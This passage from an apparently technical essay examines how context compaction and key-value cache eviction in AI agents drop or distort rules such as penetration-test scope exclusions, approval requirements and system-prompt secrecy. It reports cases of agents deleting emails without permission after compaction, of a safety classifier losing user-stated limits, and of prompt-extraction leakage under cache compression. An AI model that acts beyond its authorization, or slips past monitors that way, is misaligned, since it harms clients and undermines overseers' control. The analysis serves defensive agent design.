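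After one more message of 1,200 tokens, the messages newer than the inventory total 12,200 tokens, leaving 7,800 for the 8,000-token inventory. If Codex stops there or fills the remaining space with part of the inventory, it keeps none of the brief. The brief would survive only if Codex skipped the inventory and went on to older, shorter messages.

Once compaction drops a message, the message doesn't return, because each compaction works on the history the previous one produced. From then on, the agent depends on the summary for any exclusion the message contained.

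An operator who types only short instructions could send 400 messages of 50 tokens before reaching the cap, which is more than most tests need. Operators usually reach it by pasting in documents. A program that runs Codex unattended and passes scan results to it as user messages would reach the cap much faster.

### Inspect and the text it preserves

Inspect's summary and trimming methods keep the system messages and the original input, so an exclusion written in either place stays word for word after any number of compactions. Unlike in Codex, later messages can't push it out. A poor summary can affect only what the agent learned or received afterwards.

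Chen's experiments offer some support for this design. Among four ways of shortening the history, keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs, a layered summary in 36%, and an ordinary summary in 26%. Keeping the oldest turn as well as recent ones led to none. But every scenario in Chen's benchmark states the rule near the beginning, where that method preserves text, and follows it with a long stretch of ordinary work. The experiments therefore did not test whether the method would preserve a rule given later, such as on the third day.

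Inspect's documentation says that the input survives unchanged under summaries and trimming. It doesn't say the same of the recommended setting, which uses the model provider's own compaction where possible.

### Permissions that change during the test

A startup file contains the rules as of its last edit. Suppose that on Wednesday the client moves a patient-booking system to 10.20.9.0/24 and asks the firm to leave those addresses alone. The operator types this instruction into the conversation and the agent complies, but no file records the instruction.

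At the next compaction, Claude Code turns Wednesday's message into part of a summary and then reloads `CLAUDE.md`. If that file authorizes everything in 10.20.0.0/16 except 10.20.8.0/24, the agent now has explicit written permission to test the addresses that the client has withdrawn. Every compaction restores this outdated permission along with the original exclusion. Even a good summary may not be enough to correct this, as Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two instructions contradict each other.

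Inspect's summary method creates the same imbalance, because it keeps the old permission word for word but paraphrases its withdrawal. Codex's allowance does the opposite, because it gives recent messages priority. Wednesday's message would survive in full until the operator had sent close to 20,000 tokens of newer text, and the opening brief might be dropped long before then.

Editing the startup file fixes the conflict, but not always immediately. According to *Steering Claude Code*, Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` once, caches it for the session, and reads it again only after compaction, so an edit made on Wednesday afternoon might not reach the model until Thursday. Until then the agent relies on the operator's message, so the operator needs both the edit and the message. If Vaughan is right that Codex reads `AGENTS.md` on every turn, an edit to that file takes effect on the next turn.

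Codex supplies the current date again after compaction, which should help the model notice that a permission has expired. But the model can still misread a relative date. The operator wrote that 10.30.4.17 was allowed "until Friday". If Codex carries that message into the following week, next to a new summary and a new date, the model could easily take it to mean the coming Friday.

#### When a second model checks the agent

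Claude Code has a mode in which a separate model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the limit in a later message, even if the agent judges that some condition has been met.

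The classifier may not catch an agent that has forgotten a limit. Anthropic explains that Claude Code does not store these limits as rules. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check to find them, so if compaction removes the message that states a limit, the classifier can lose the limit too. Its general rules still apply, but they don't distinguish 10.20.9.0/24 from the block next to it.

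A scope file helps the classifier even less. Claude Code sends the classifier user messages, the contents of `CLAUDE.md` and most tool calls, but no tool results. It withholds the results so that hostile text from a web page can't influence the check. When the agent reads an exclusion from `scope.yaml`, the exclusion arrives in a tool result, so the classifier never receives it by that route, even before the first compaction.

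Approvals are narrower than limits. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval covers that one action unless the user says otherwise. If compaction removes an approval, the classifier goes back to blocking the action, which causes an interruption. Losing a limit is worse, because an action the classifier would have blocked can now run without anyone being told.

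Claude Code also keeps some permissions outside the conversation text. A skill can allow the agent to use certain tools without asking. This permission ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. The model might still read that it may run a command freely, but the harness would apply its usual permission rules again.

#### "Continue"

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a user's instruction to wait for permission in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a tool for deleting emails and asked it to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not approve any deletions.

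In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the instruction (37%).

In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so "continue" looked like permission to start deleting. The same could happen in the fictional engagement if the agent is waiting for approval to guess passwords and the summary lists password guessing as the next step. An operator who types "continue" would mean the work already approved, but the agent could learn what that work was only from the summary.

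Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent's context contained the rule again in all 100 sessions, but it also still contained the summary.

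## What summaries leave out, and how losses add up

Unless the harness preserves or reloads a rule, the rule lasts only as long as each new summary includes it. Summaries seem to lose limits more often than other content. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared what users asked for in real sessions with a coding agent to the summaries that followed. The summaries dropped about 37% of the limits on what the agent should do or touch, but only 6% of the requirements for what it should build.

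### Why a restriction is easy to drop

That gap has been measured, but the explanations for it are mostly inferences. The most obvious one is timing. Anthropic concedes in its 2025 article on context engineering that a lost detail may matter only later. According to the article, Claude Code's summaries preserved architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, all of which help with the next piece of work. Anthropic also advises developers to tune their summary prompts on records of complex jobs, first to capture everything relevant and then to cut what is superfluous. An instruction to stay out of a system would look superfluous if the agent never came near that system in those jobs.

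Salle and colleagues similarly suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and that it needs the constraints only to continue correctly. Their own figures fit this explanation. So does the finding by Wang and colleagues that, of five types of instruction, summaries least often kept those about how to work. But neither team varied how soon a rule would next matter. A direct test would compare summaries of two histories containing the same exclusion, one in which the agent is about to reach the excluded range and one in which it is working elsewhere.

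Another likely reason is that obeying a restriction produces no progress to report. When an agent builds a feature, it appears in the list of finished work, so the summary records the requirement almost automatically. After a week of leaving the hospital range alone, the agent has no command, finding or file to show for it. Nobody has isolated this effect either, though Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support. In some coding sessions, the agent restated a constraint while it worked, and they think this helped the constraint survive by putting it back into the recent history. In the fictional engagement, the password caveat would probably come up whenever the agent found a login page, but the hospital exclusion would come up only if the agent considered a target there.

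A restriction can also depend on a word or two, like the "until Friday" in the permission for the extra host. If a summary changes "except" to "and" in "Test 10.20.0.0/16 except 10.20.8.0/24", it lists the hospital range as a target, and if it drops the "not" from a ban, the ban becomes an order. Findings are less fragile, because a note about an outdated web server usually includes an address, a port and a version number, and it stays mostly useful without one of them. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, state that summarization discards edge cases and exceptions first, but they didn't test exceptions separately from other rules, so this too is an inference.

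Some evidence on omissions and single-word errors comes from medicine. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate". A physician can catch this error by opening the chart, but an agent's model has only the summary unless the harness gives it access to the full record.

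Finally, many restrictions differ from what a model would otherwise assume. Zahn and Chana used such rules in their experiments, including a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three and a ban on a popular caching program. If a rule like this disappears, the model makes the usual choice and its work looks normal. In a penetration test, the usual choice would be to treat every address in the target range as a target. It's unclear whether unusual rules are also more likely to disappear, since Zahn and Chana didn't include ordinary ones for comparison.

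### Summaries of research that claim too much

The largest body of evidence on lost qualifiers comes from summaries of scientific papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles. The study checked whether each text stated its results in any of three broad forms: as a claim about a whole category of people or things, in the present tense, or as a recommendation.

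One of the abstracts reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by saying that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

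Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals. For Llama 3.3, the odds were 39 times as high. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of the model's 100 summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried three prompts: a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many more broad conclusions each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained than the abstracts did.

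| Model | Simple request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the prompt works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. Adding "be accurate" to a summary prompt may therefore not protect the rules.

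The Claude models did best. Summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a broad conclusion in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as in the abstracts, and that difference only narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude may therefore still have overgeneralized, though less than the other models.

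Human experts had also summarized the 100 full articles, for a medical newsletter. The study did not find their summaries more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for the experts' summaries. So a summary can be short without being too broad, at least when a specialist writes it for other specialists.

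#### What this implies for agent histories

These percentages don't carry over to agents. An abstract is a few hundred words long and its qualifiers belong to its main claim, whereas an exclusion may be one line among 150,000 tokens of scan output. A chatbot also summarizes research for a person, who may prefer a plain statement, while an agent's summary is for a model that has to continue the work. Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, such as a shift from past to present tense, would be harmless in most rules. But if permission to test a host ended on Friday, changing "was in scope" to "is in scope" would wrongly indicate that testing is still allowed.

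Given the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened a narrow conclusion in 48 of 100 summaries and narrowed a broad one in only 3. If models err in the same direction when they summarize rules of engagement, they will widen the agent's authority more often than they restrict it. It is reasonable to suspect this, but a study of journal abstracts can't confirm it.

### Newer models and the loss of "may"

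The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for a related error, where rewriting makes a text sound more or less certain than the original. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the model Qwen3 8B rewrote this to say that lung disease was the explanation.

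Five models paraphrased or simplified sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human opinion somewhat better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed with each other, so the figures are rough. When the models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, but Llama 3.3, for example, made medical sentences less certain more often than more certain.

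Tests on whole documents resemble compaction more closely than tests on single sentences do. When the models rewrote or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. In full radiology findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. Belem and colleagues checked their method for sentences against human judgments, but they haven't done the same for their method for documents.

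These results undercut some of the practical advice from the earlier study. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, because they found 76% lower odds of broad conclusions at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more distortion at zero, depending on the model. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude. But in the newer study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, changed the certainty of 48% of the scientific findings it paraphrased, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 nano. The much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% when asked to rewrite findings as news. Both sets of results may be right, because the earlier study measured scope and the newer one measured certainty. But a developer can't rely on a brand of model or a temperature setting to preserve qualifiers.

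Prompts helped a little. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. This reduced the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty from 51% to 40%. The explicit instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases roughly equal, which the other two instructions had not done. Naming the property to preserve therefore seems to work better than asking for accuracy in general.

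In a scientific paper, "may" usually expresses doubt, but in rules of engagement it usually grants permission. If a summary strengthened "the agent may guess passwords on test accounts" to "guess passwords on test accounts", it would turn an option into a task. Belem and colleagues tested claims, not permissions, so their findings apply here only by analogy.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent that compacts repeatedly doesn't go back to the original conversation each time. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, gives the procedure as a formula, which he takes from earlier work on memory for long dialogues:

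```
m(t+1) = summarize(m(t), c(t+1))
```

Here m(t) is the summary after t compactions, and c(t+1) is the conversation since then. The opening message of the fictional engagement is part of c(1), so only the first summary draws on it directly. The model writes each later summary from the previous one and the conversation since. If m(t) lacks a rule and c(t+1) doesn't repeat it, the model has no source for the rule when it writes m(t+1). The rule can come back if the operator restates it or the agent reopens the scope file. If m(t) contains an altered version of the rule, the model bases every later summary on that version.

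If the summary stays the same size, compression also increases with each compaction. A 3,000-token summary of the first 150,000 tokens compresses them 50 to 1. After 20 compactions, a summary of that size covers about three million tokens, at 1,000 to 1. It also has to include recent work, so each compaction can drop an old rule that earlier ones kept.

The password caveat might weaken like this over three compactions:

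| Version | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "No password guessing on live accounts without the client's approval" | |
| Summary 1 | "Password guessing on live accounts needs approval" | Who must approve |
| Summary 2 | "Check before guessing passwords on sensitive accounts" | The need for approval, and most of the accounts |
| Summary 3 | "Found 40 accounts on 10.20.3.9. Password guessing still to do" | Any condition |

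An agent working from summary 1 could accept approval from the operator, who may have no authority to give it. In summary 2, "check" might mean only looking up whether accounts lock after failed attempts, and the agent has to decide which accounts are "sensitive". Summary 3 omits the rule and lists the password guessing that the rule restricted as unfinished work.

Each version is an acceptable summary of the one before it. A reviewer who compared summary 2 only with summary 1 might approve it, because the size of the change is obvious only when summary 2 is compared with the original.

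#### Do errors really accumulate?

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) compares this process to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. That study mainly used chains of translation. Belem and colleagues ran a similar test on expressed certainty. They had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

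Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but errors in radiology reports kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently changed 20% of the sentences that were still intact, the total after five would have been 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Probably some sentences are easy to distort and change early, while others are harder to distort. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific ones, which may be why they continued to change. Rules of engagement also contain many qualifying words, so radiology may be the better comparison.

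Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation, stating each one once, and then summarized the conversation three times with more work in between. On average over five runs, 91% of the constraints were still correct after the first summary, 62% after the second and 46% after the third.

Their figures also suggest that a rule can disappear in one step instead of weakening gradually as the password caveat did. After the first summary, 9% of the constraints were partly right and none were missing. After the second, 37% were missing. Even if all of that 9% were among them, the other 28% must have gone from fully correct to missing in a single step. Checking summaries for weakened wording would therefore miss many of the losses.

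In another experiment, Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then asked for 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. But when the model lost some of the constraints, it kept working confidently and broke them without any sign that something was missing. A question about a particular drug reveals a gap in the summary, but probably nobody asks an agent during a penetration test which addresses it must avoid.

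### When a summary collapses

A long record can also disappear almost entirely in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a document of strategies and useful code and rewrites it as it completes tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps such as email.

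| | Length of the document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

At step 61 the model rewrote the document, cutting it to 1/150 of its previous length. The agent then did worse than it would have with no document. Zhang and colleagues consider this a risk of any method that has a model rewrite its whole accumulated context, but their evidence is one case study, which can't show how often such collapses happen.

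The document contained advice on how to succeed at tasks, so losing it lowered the score. Losing an exclusion might leave the score unchanged or even raise it, because the agent would have more machines to attack. The four rules of the fictional engagement take up perhaps 100 tokens, so they could survive a collapse to 122 tokens only if the summary contained almost nothing else. Software can easily detect a collapse from the summary's length, but not the loss of only the words "until Friday", which barely changes the length.

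Zhang and colleagues also describe a milder tendency, brevity bias, in which repeatedly rewriting instructions makes them short and generic. They cite earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, where rewriting kept producing near-identical requests for tests to ensure that methods behave as expected. The equivalent in a security test would be "stay within the authorized scope", which is correct but useless to an agent that no longer has a record of the scope.

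### The chance that every rule survives

A simple model shows how small losses add up. Suppose that each rule survives each compaction with probability p, regardless of what happens to the other rules or what happened in earlier compactions. "Survives" means that the rule keeps its full meaning, so "needs approval" in summary 1 above would count as a loss. One rule then survives n compactions with probability p^n, and k rules all survive with probability

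```
(p^n)^k = p^(kn)
```

For eight rules, five compactions and p = 0.99, the probability that every rule survives is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. A summarizer that preserves any given rule 99 times out of 100 at each compaction would still lose at least one of the eight in about a third of tests. The value of p is only illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes with it.

| p | 1 compaction | 5 compactions | 20 compactions |
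|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.13 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

All the figures are for eight rules. To have a 95% chance of keeping all eight through 20 compactions, p would have to be about 0.9997, or one loss in roughly 3,000 opportunities. A rule that the harness preserves or reloads word for word has a p of 1. If six of the eight rules were handled this way and the other two had a p of 0.99, the chance of keeping all eight through 20 compactions would be 0.67, up from 0.20 with all eight at 0.99.

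#### Why p may change from round to round

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but the available data don't fit that assumption well. In the experiment by Zahn and Chana, 91% of the constraints survived the first summary, but only 68% of those were still correct after the second, and 74% of the remainder after the third. If the first rate had continued, about 75% would have survived all three rounds instead of 46%. The overall compression also rose with each round, from 9:1 to 17:1 and then 31:1, which may explain the faster losses.

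Salle and colleagues found the opposite pattern with three rules against cheating in a programming task. On average, 31% of the rules were missing from the first summary. At that rate, 97% would have been missing by the tenth, but only 64% were. This average combines models that drop rules at very different rates and compact at different rates, so the later figures come largely from the models that compact most. Neither set of results supports a single value of p.

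Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept fewer constraints as the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Compacting earlier could therefore raise p, but it also raises n. An agent that compacts every 50,000 tokens instead of every 150,000 does so about three times as often. If p is 0.97 for the longer stretches, compacting more often helps only if p for the shorter ones exceeds the cube root of 0.97, about 0.99. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is better over a whole session.

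#### Why rules may not be independent

A model might list all the limits under one heading and keep or drop the whole list. In the extreme case, eight rules are always kept or lost together. With p = 0.99, the chance that all of them survive five compactions is then 0.95, compared with 0.67 if the rules were independent. The average number of lost rules is the same, about 0.4 per test, because losses are rarer but larger. The chance of losing all eight rises from about one in 30 billion to one in 20. Context collapse is a loss of this kind, and the formula for independent rules greatly understates its risk.

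Some rules are also more likely to be lost than others. Suppose that seven of the eight each have a 0.999 probability of surviving each compaction, because they come up in daily work, and the eighth, an exclusion, has a probability of 0.93. The chance that all eight survive five compactions is again about 0.67. But if any rules are lost, the exclusion is among them about 93% of the time, compared with 15% if all eight were equally likely to survive.

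## Compression that leaves no readable summary

If a summary drops the hospital exclusion, an operator can read the summary and see that it's missing. Two other techniques produce no readable summary. Key-value cache compression deletes some of the numbers a model has computed from its input but leaves the input text unchanged. OpenAI's compaction endpoint replaces older history with an encrypted item. The two techniques have little in common technically. Researchers have measured how cache compression affects instructions, but there is no evidence so far that the encrypted item causes the same losses.

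### The key-value cache

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it computes a key and a value for every token. Both are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model computes another list, the query, from the latest token and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. The better a key matches the query, the more that token's value contributes to the result:

```
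attention = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V
```

Here q is the query, K and V contain the keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model can store them in a key-value cache. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that without the cache, the model would have to recompute them for all previous tokens at every step. The discount for repeated text comes from reusing such stored results between calls, which discards nothing.

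The cache takes a lot of memory, however. *PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At 150,000 tokens that is about 22 GB, which would nearly fill the 24 GB graphics card used in the paper's experiments, before counting the model itself. Some systems therefore set a memory budget and evict (delete) entries to stay within it.

Eviction can remove a rule from the model's key-value cache while the rule is still in the transcript. The log may show that the harness sent the exclusion of 10.20.8.0/24, but the model can't attend to those tokens once their keys and values are gone. The entries for later tokens may still carry some information about the rule, because the model computed them while the rule was in the cache. Eviction can also remove only some of a rule's tokens, and nobody can read the cache to see which.

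### How a method chooses what to discard

An eviction policy has to estimate which tokens the model will need. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five policies and hypothesised about which instructions each one favours.

| Policy | What it keeps | What it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent ones | Later instructions |
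| H2O | Tokens that received the most attention overall | Later instructions |
| SnapKV | Tokens that the last few tokens attend to most | Later instructions |
| TOVA | Tokens that the very last token attends to most | Forcefully worded instructions |
| K-Norm | Tokens whose keys have a small norm (length as a vector) | Earlier instructions |

StreamingLLM is the easiest method to work through because it ignores what the text means. It always keeps the first four tokens, which models rely on for stable output, and uses the rest of its budget for the end of the text. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens, where the first 80 state the rules of engagement and the other 120 describe the format of the final report. If StreamingLLM removes half the tokens, it keeps tokens 1 to 4 and 105 to 200.

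| Order | Entries removed | Rules kept | Format instructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 30% | 20 of 80 tokens | 120 of 120 |
| Rules first | 50% | 4 of 80 | 96 of 120 |
| Format first | 50% | 80 of 80 | 20 of 120 |

If the rules came first and half the entries were gone, the agent would still format its report fairly well but would keep almost none of its limits.

### A secrecy rule under compression

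Chen and colleagues ran all five policies on two models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from a modified version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as answering in a required language. The compression ratio r is the share of cache entries that the policy removes, from 0 (no compression) to 1 (an empty cache).

StreamingLLM, the first method tested, didn't weaken all instructions equally. In prompts with several instructions, the models almost always answered in the required language at low compression, but this ability declined quickly as the compression ratio r rose. Some instructions are harder to follow from partial information, even when the prompt contains only one. But performance declined sooner and in a different pattern when prompts contained several instructions, which suggests that competition for space in the cache also matters.

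In the main experiment, the system prompt contained two instructions, a defence and a directive. The defence told the model not to disclose its instructions and to answer any request for them with a fixed refusal. The directive was an IFEval task. Chen and colleagues compressed only the system prompt and then sent one of two requests. An ordinary request tested whether the model followed the directive. An extraction request asked the model to repeat all previous instructions, and the score was roughly the share of the directive's words that appeared in the reply in the right order.

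When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive even at very high compression, but they soon stopped keeping it secret. Someone who tested only whether the models still followed the directive would have noticed little change. As r increased, leakage rose sharply and then fell again.

To leak the directive, a model must both ignore the defence and still have the directive's text. A rough formula is

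```
leakage = (1 − s) · t
```

where s is the share of replies that keep the secret and t is the share of the text the model can still reproduce. With made-up numbers, the curve looks like this:

| Compression | s | t | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Very high | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

So leakage falls at the end because the model has lost the secret too, and the defence is no stronger. A penetration test could have a similar dangerous middle range of compression, where the agent has lost the exclusion but retains the target range and how to attack it. An agent that has lost nearly everything may attack fewer forbidden machines, but only because it can no longer carry out the test.

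#### Order and uneven loss

When Chen and colleagues put the directive first and the defence last, the models got worse at following the directive much sooner. The models usually followed the later instruction better, but swapping the order didn't exactly reverse the results, which varied with the policy and the model.

To find out why, they counted the entries that each policy kept from each instruction. When the defence came first, the policies that preserved the directive well had kept most of the directive's entries and removed more of the defence's. StreamingLLM and SnapKV removed entries especially unevenly and were also the most likely to leak. TOVA tended to keep more of the defence whichever instruction came first, perhaps because commands carry more weight.

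Removing the same share of each instruction wasn't enough to prevent failures, though. K-Norm came closest to doing this, but it chose the entries badly, and the models both leaked and followed the directive poorly.

#### Two remedies

Chen and colleagues tried a whitelist, which forces the policy to keep chosen tokens, and used it to protect only the part of the defence that forbids disclosure and gives the fixed refusal. They also tried fair eviction, which gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. Neither remedy changed the total budget, so protecting one token meant dropping another.

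The table shows the average of the gain in accuracy on the directive and the reduction in leakage, for compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7. A score of 0.20 could mean that leakage fell by 0.40 while accuracy stayed the same.

| Policy | Whitelist, Llama3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair, Llama3 | Fair, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
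| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Every score is positive, but some of the smallest are within their margins of error. When the average also includes lower compression ratios, fair eviction makes K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5. The whitelist stops working above r = 0.7, where the protected tokens alone exceed the budget.

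In the 200-token example, fair eviction would keep 41 of the 80 tokens of rules instead of 4. But StreamingLLM would still favour the end of each part, so an exclusion written in tokens 5 to 43 would be lost. A whitelist could protect the exclusion, provided someone who controls the cache knows which words matter.

### From a fixed prompt to a long session

Chen and colleagues compressed a fixed system prompt, whereas an agent's cache has to shrink while the history grows. They expect similar problems in agents but didn't test for them. Chatterjee tested long sessions, but with programming facts instead of prohibitions. Each session defined names and rules early on, continued with unrelated work up to 100,000 tokens, and ended with a request for code that depended on the definitions. The cache could hold only 2,048 tokens. In five of these sessions, the code passed 3% of the checks with SnapKV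 and 40% with H2O.

SnapKV did so badly because it ranks old tokens by their relevance to the current prompt, and the request that needs the definitions hasn't arrived yet. Li, Lou and Li (2026), in *IntentKV*, make the same criticism of policies that rank a whole history by one prompt. A rule excluding a hospital has the same problem while the agent is scanning another range.

Chatterjee's own method uses the agent's plan to keep whatever later steps will need. It kept over 99% of the necessary tokens, but the pass rate still fell from 93% to 64% as the definitions moved from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens before their use. In many of the failed answers, the model included all the right facts but applied them wrongly. When Chatterjee also renumbered the surviving tokens so that the model treated them as close together, the pass rate stayed between 97% and 100%. This approach would preserve an exclusion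 in the rules of engagement only if the planner listed it as something every scan needs. The planner might leave it out, because a scan can run without it.

Another option is to pin the system prompt, so that the policy can never evict it. In *MemDecay*, Matam and Kim (2026) planted facts in different parts of short agent histories, halved the cache, and asked models about the facts. With pinning, the models recalled 21 to 24 of the 24 facts in the system prompt, as many as with a full cache. With a StreamingLLM-style policy, they recalled at most 2. However, with pinning they recalled only 0 to 7 of the 24 facts in the opening user message, compared with 11 to 20 under an H2O-style policy. The models were tiny and the histories had at most about 1,700 tokens, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. Pinning protected the system prompt, but a rule that the user typed at the start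 would have been among the first things evicted.

It's unclear how many working agents face this risk. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) reports that most of these methods work in the lab but far fewer work in real deployments. NVIDIA's *Long Context* gives two reasons. Many systems compute attention with a fast method that doesn't expose the scores most eviction policies need, and evicting scattered tokens frees no memory when the system allocates it in fixed-size pages. A firm that runs an open model on its own hardware can check whether its software evicts entries, but one that rents a model usually has to rely on what the provider tells it.

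### OpenAI's encrypted item

The application sends OpenAI's endpoint the whole conversation history, which must still fit in the context window, and gets back a shorter list to use in its place. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* says this list consists of all the user messages followed by one compaction item, whose content is encrypted. In its developer guide, OpenAI calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

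The item's contents are not entirely clear. Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which might suggest stored internal numbers such as cache entries. But the guide refers to the model producing a "summary", and the sample response in the reference lists 438 output tokens, 64 of them for reasoning. The item therefore looks more like text that a model wrote and the server then encrypted. If so, its weaknesses are probably closer to those found in research on written summaries than to those found in research on cache eviction, though neither measures what this item loses.

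In the fictional engagement, the operator typed all four rules in user messages, so the endpoint should return them word for word. The reference mentions no cap like the one in Codex's local summaries. If the agent had instead read the rules from `scope.yaml`, they would be in a tool result, and only the encrypted item could carry them forward.

OpenAI also offers automatic compaction, which starts when the history passes a threshold the developer sets. The guide suggests that an application can save time by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. Doing so also drops the operator's original messages, so the exclusion then depends on that item, even though a user typed the exclusion. For the separate endpoint, however, the guide says developers should pass on the output without removing anything.

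Codex handles rules in its developer instructions, which rank above user messages, differently. According to Cunningham's *core*, a change to the Codex source code, Codex removes old developer messages from the compacted history and inserts the current ones. The exclusion should therefore be restored from the developer instructions, whatever the item contains.

#### What an operator can still check

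| Question | Can the operator find out? |
|---|---|
| Are the user's messages still there, unchanged? | Yes, by reading the returned list |
| What did the history contain before compaction? | Yes, if the application saved a copy |
| How large was the output of the compaction? | Yes, from the token count |
| Does the agent still behave as if it knows the rule? | Partly, by asking it or watching its commands |
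| Does the item contain the exclusion, and in what words? | No |
| Does it attribute a claim about scope to the client or to a web page? | No |
| What changed between one item and the next? | No |

Behavioural tests can reveal a missing rule, but a correct answer doesn't show that the rule is in the compacted item, because the agent may have taken the rule from a user message that the endpoint kept. The token count could reveal a context collapse, but not a smaller loss.

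#### The case for encryption, and its cost

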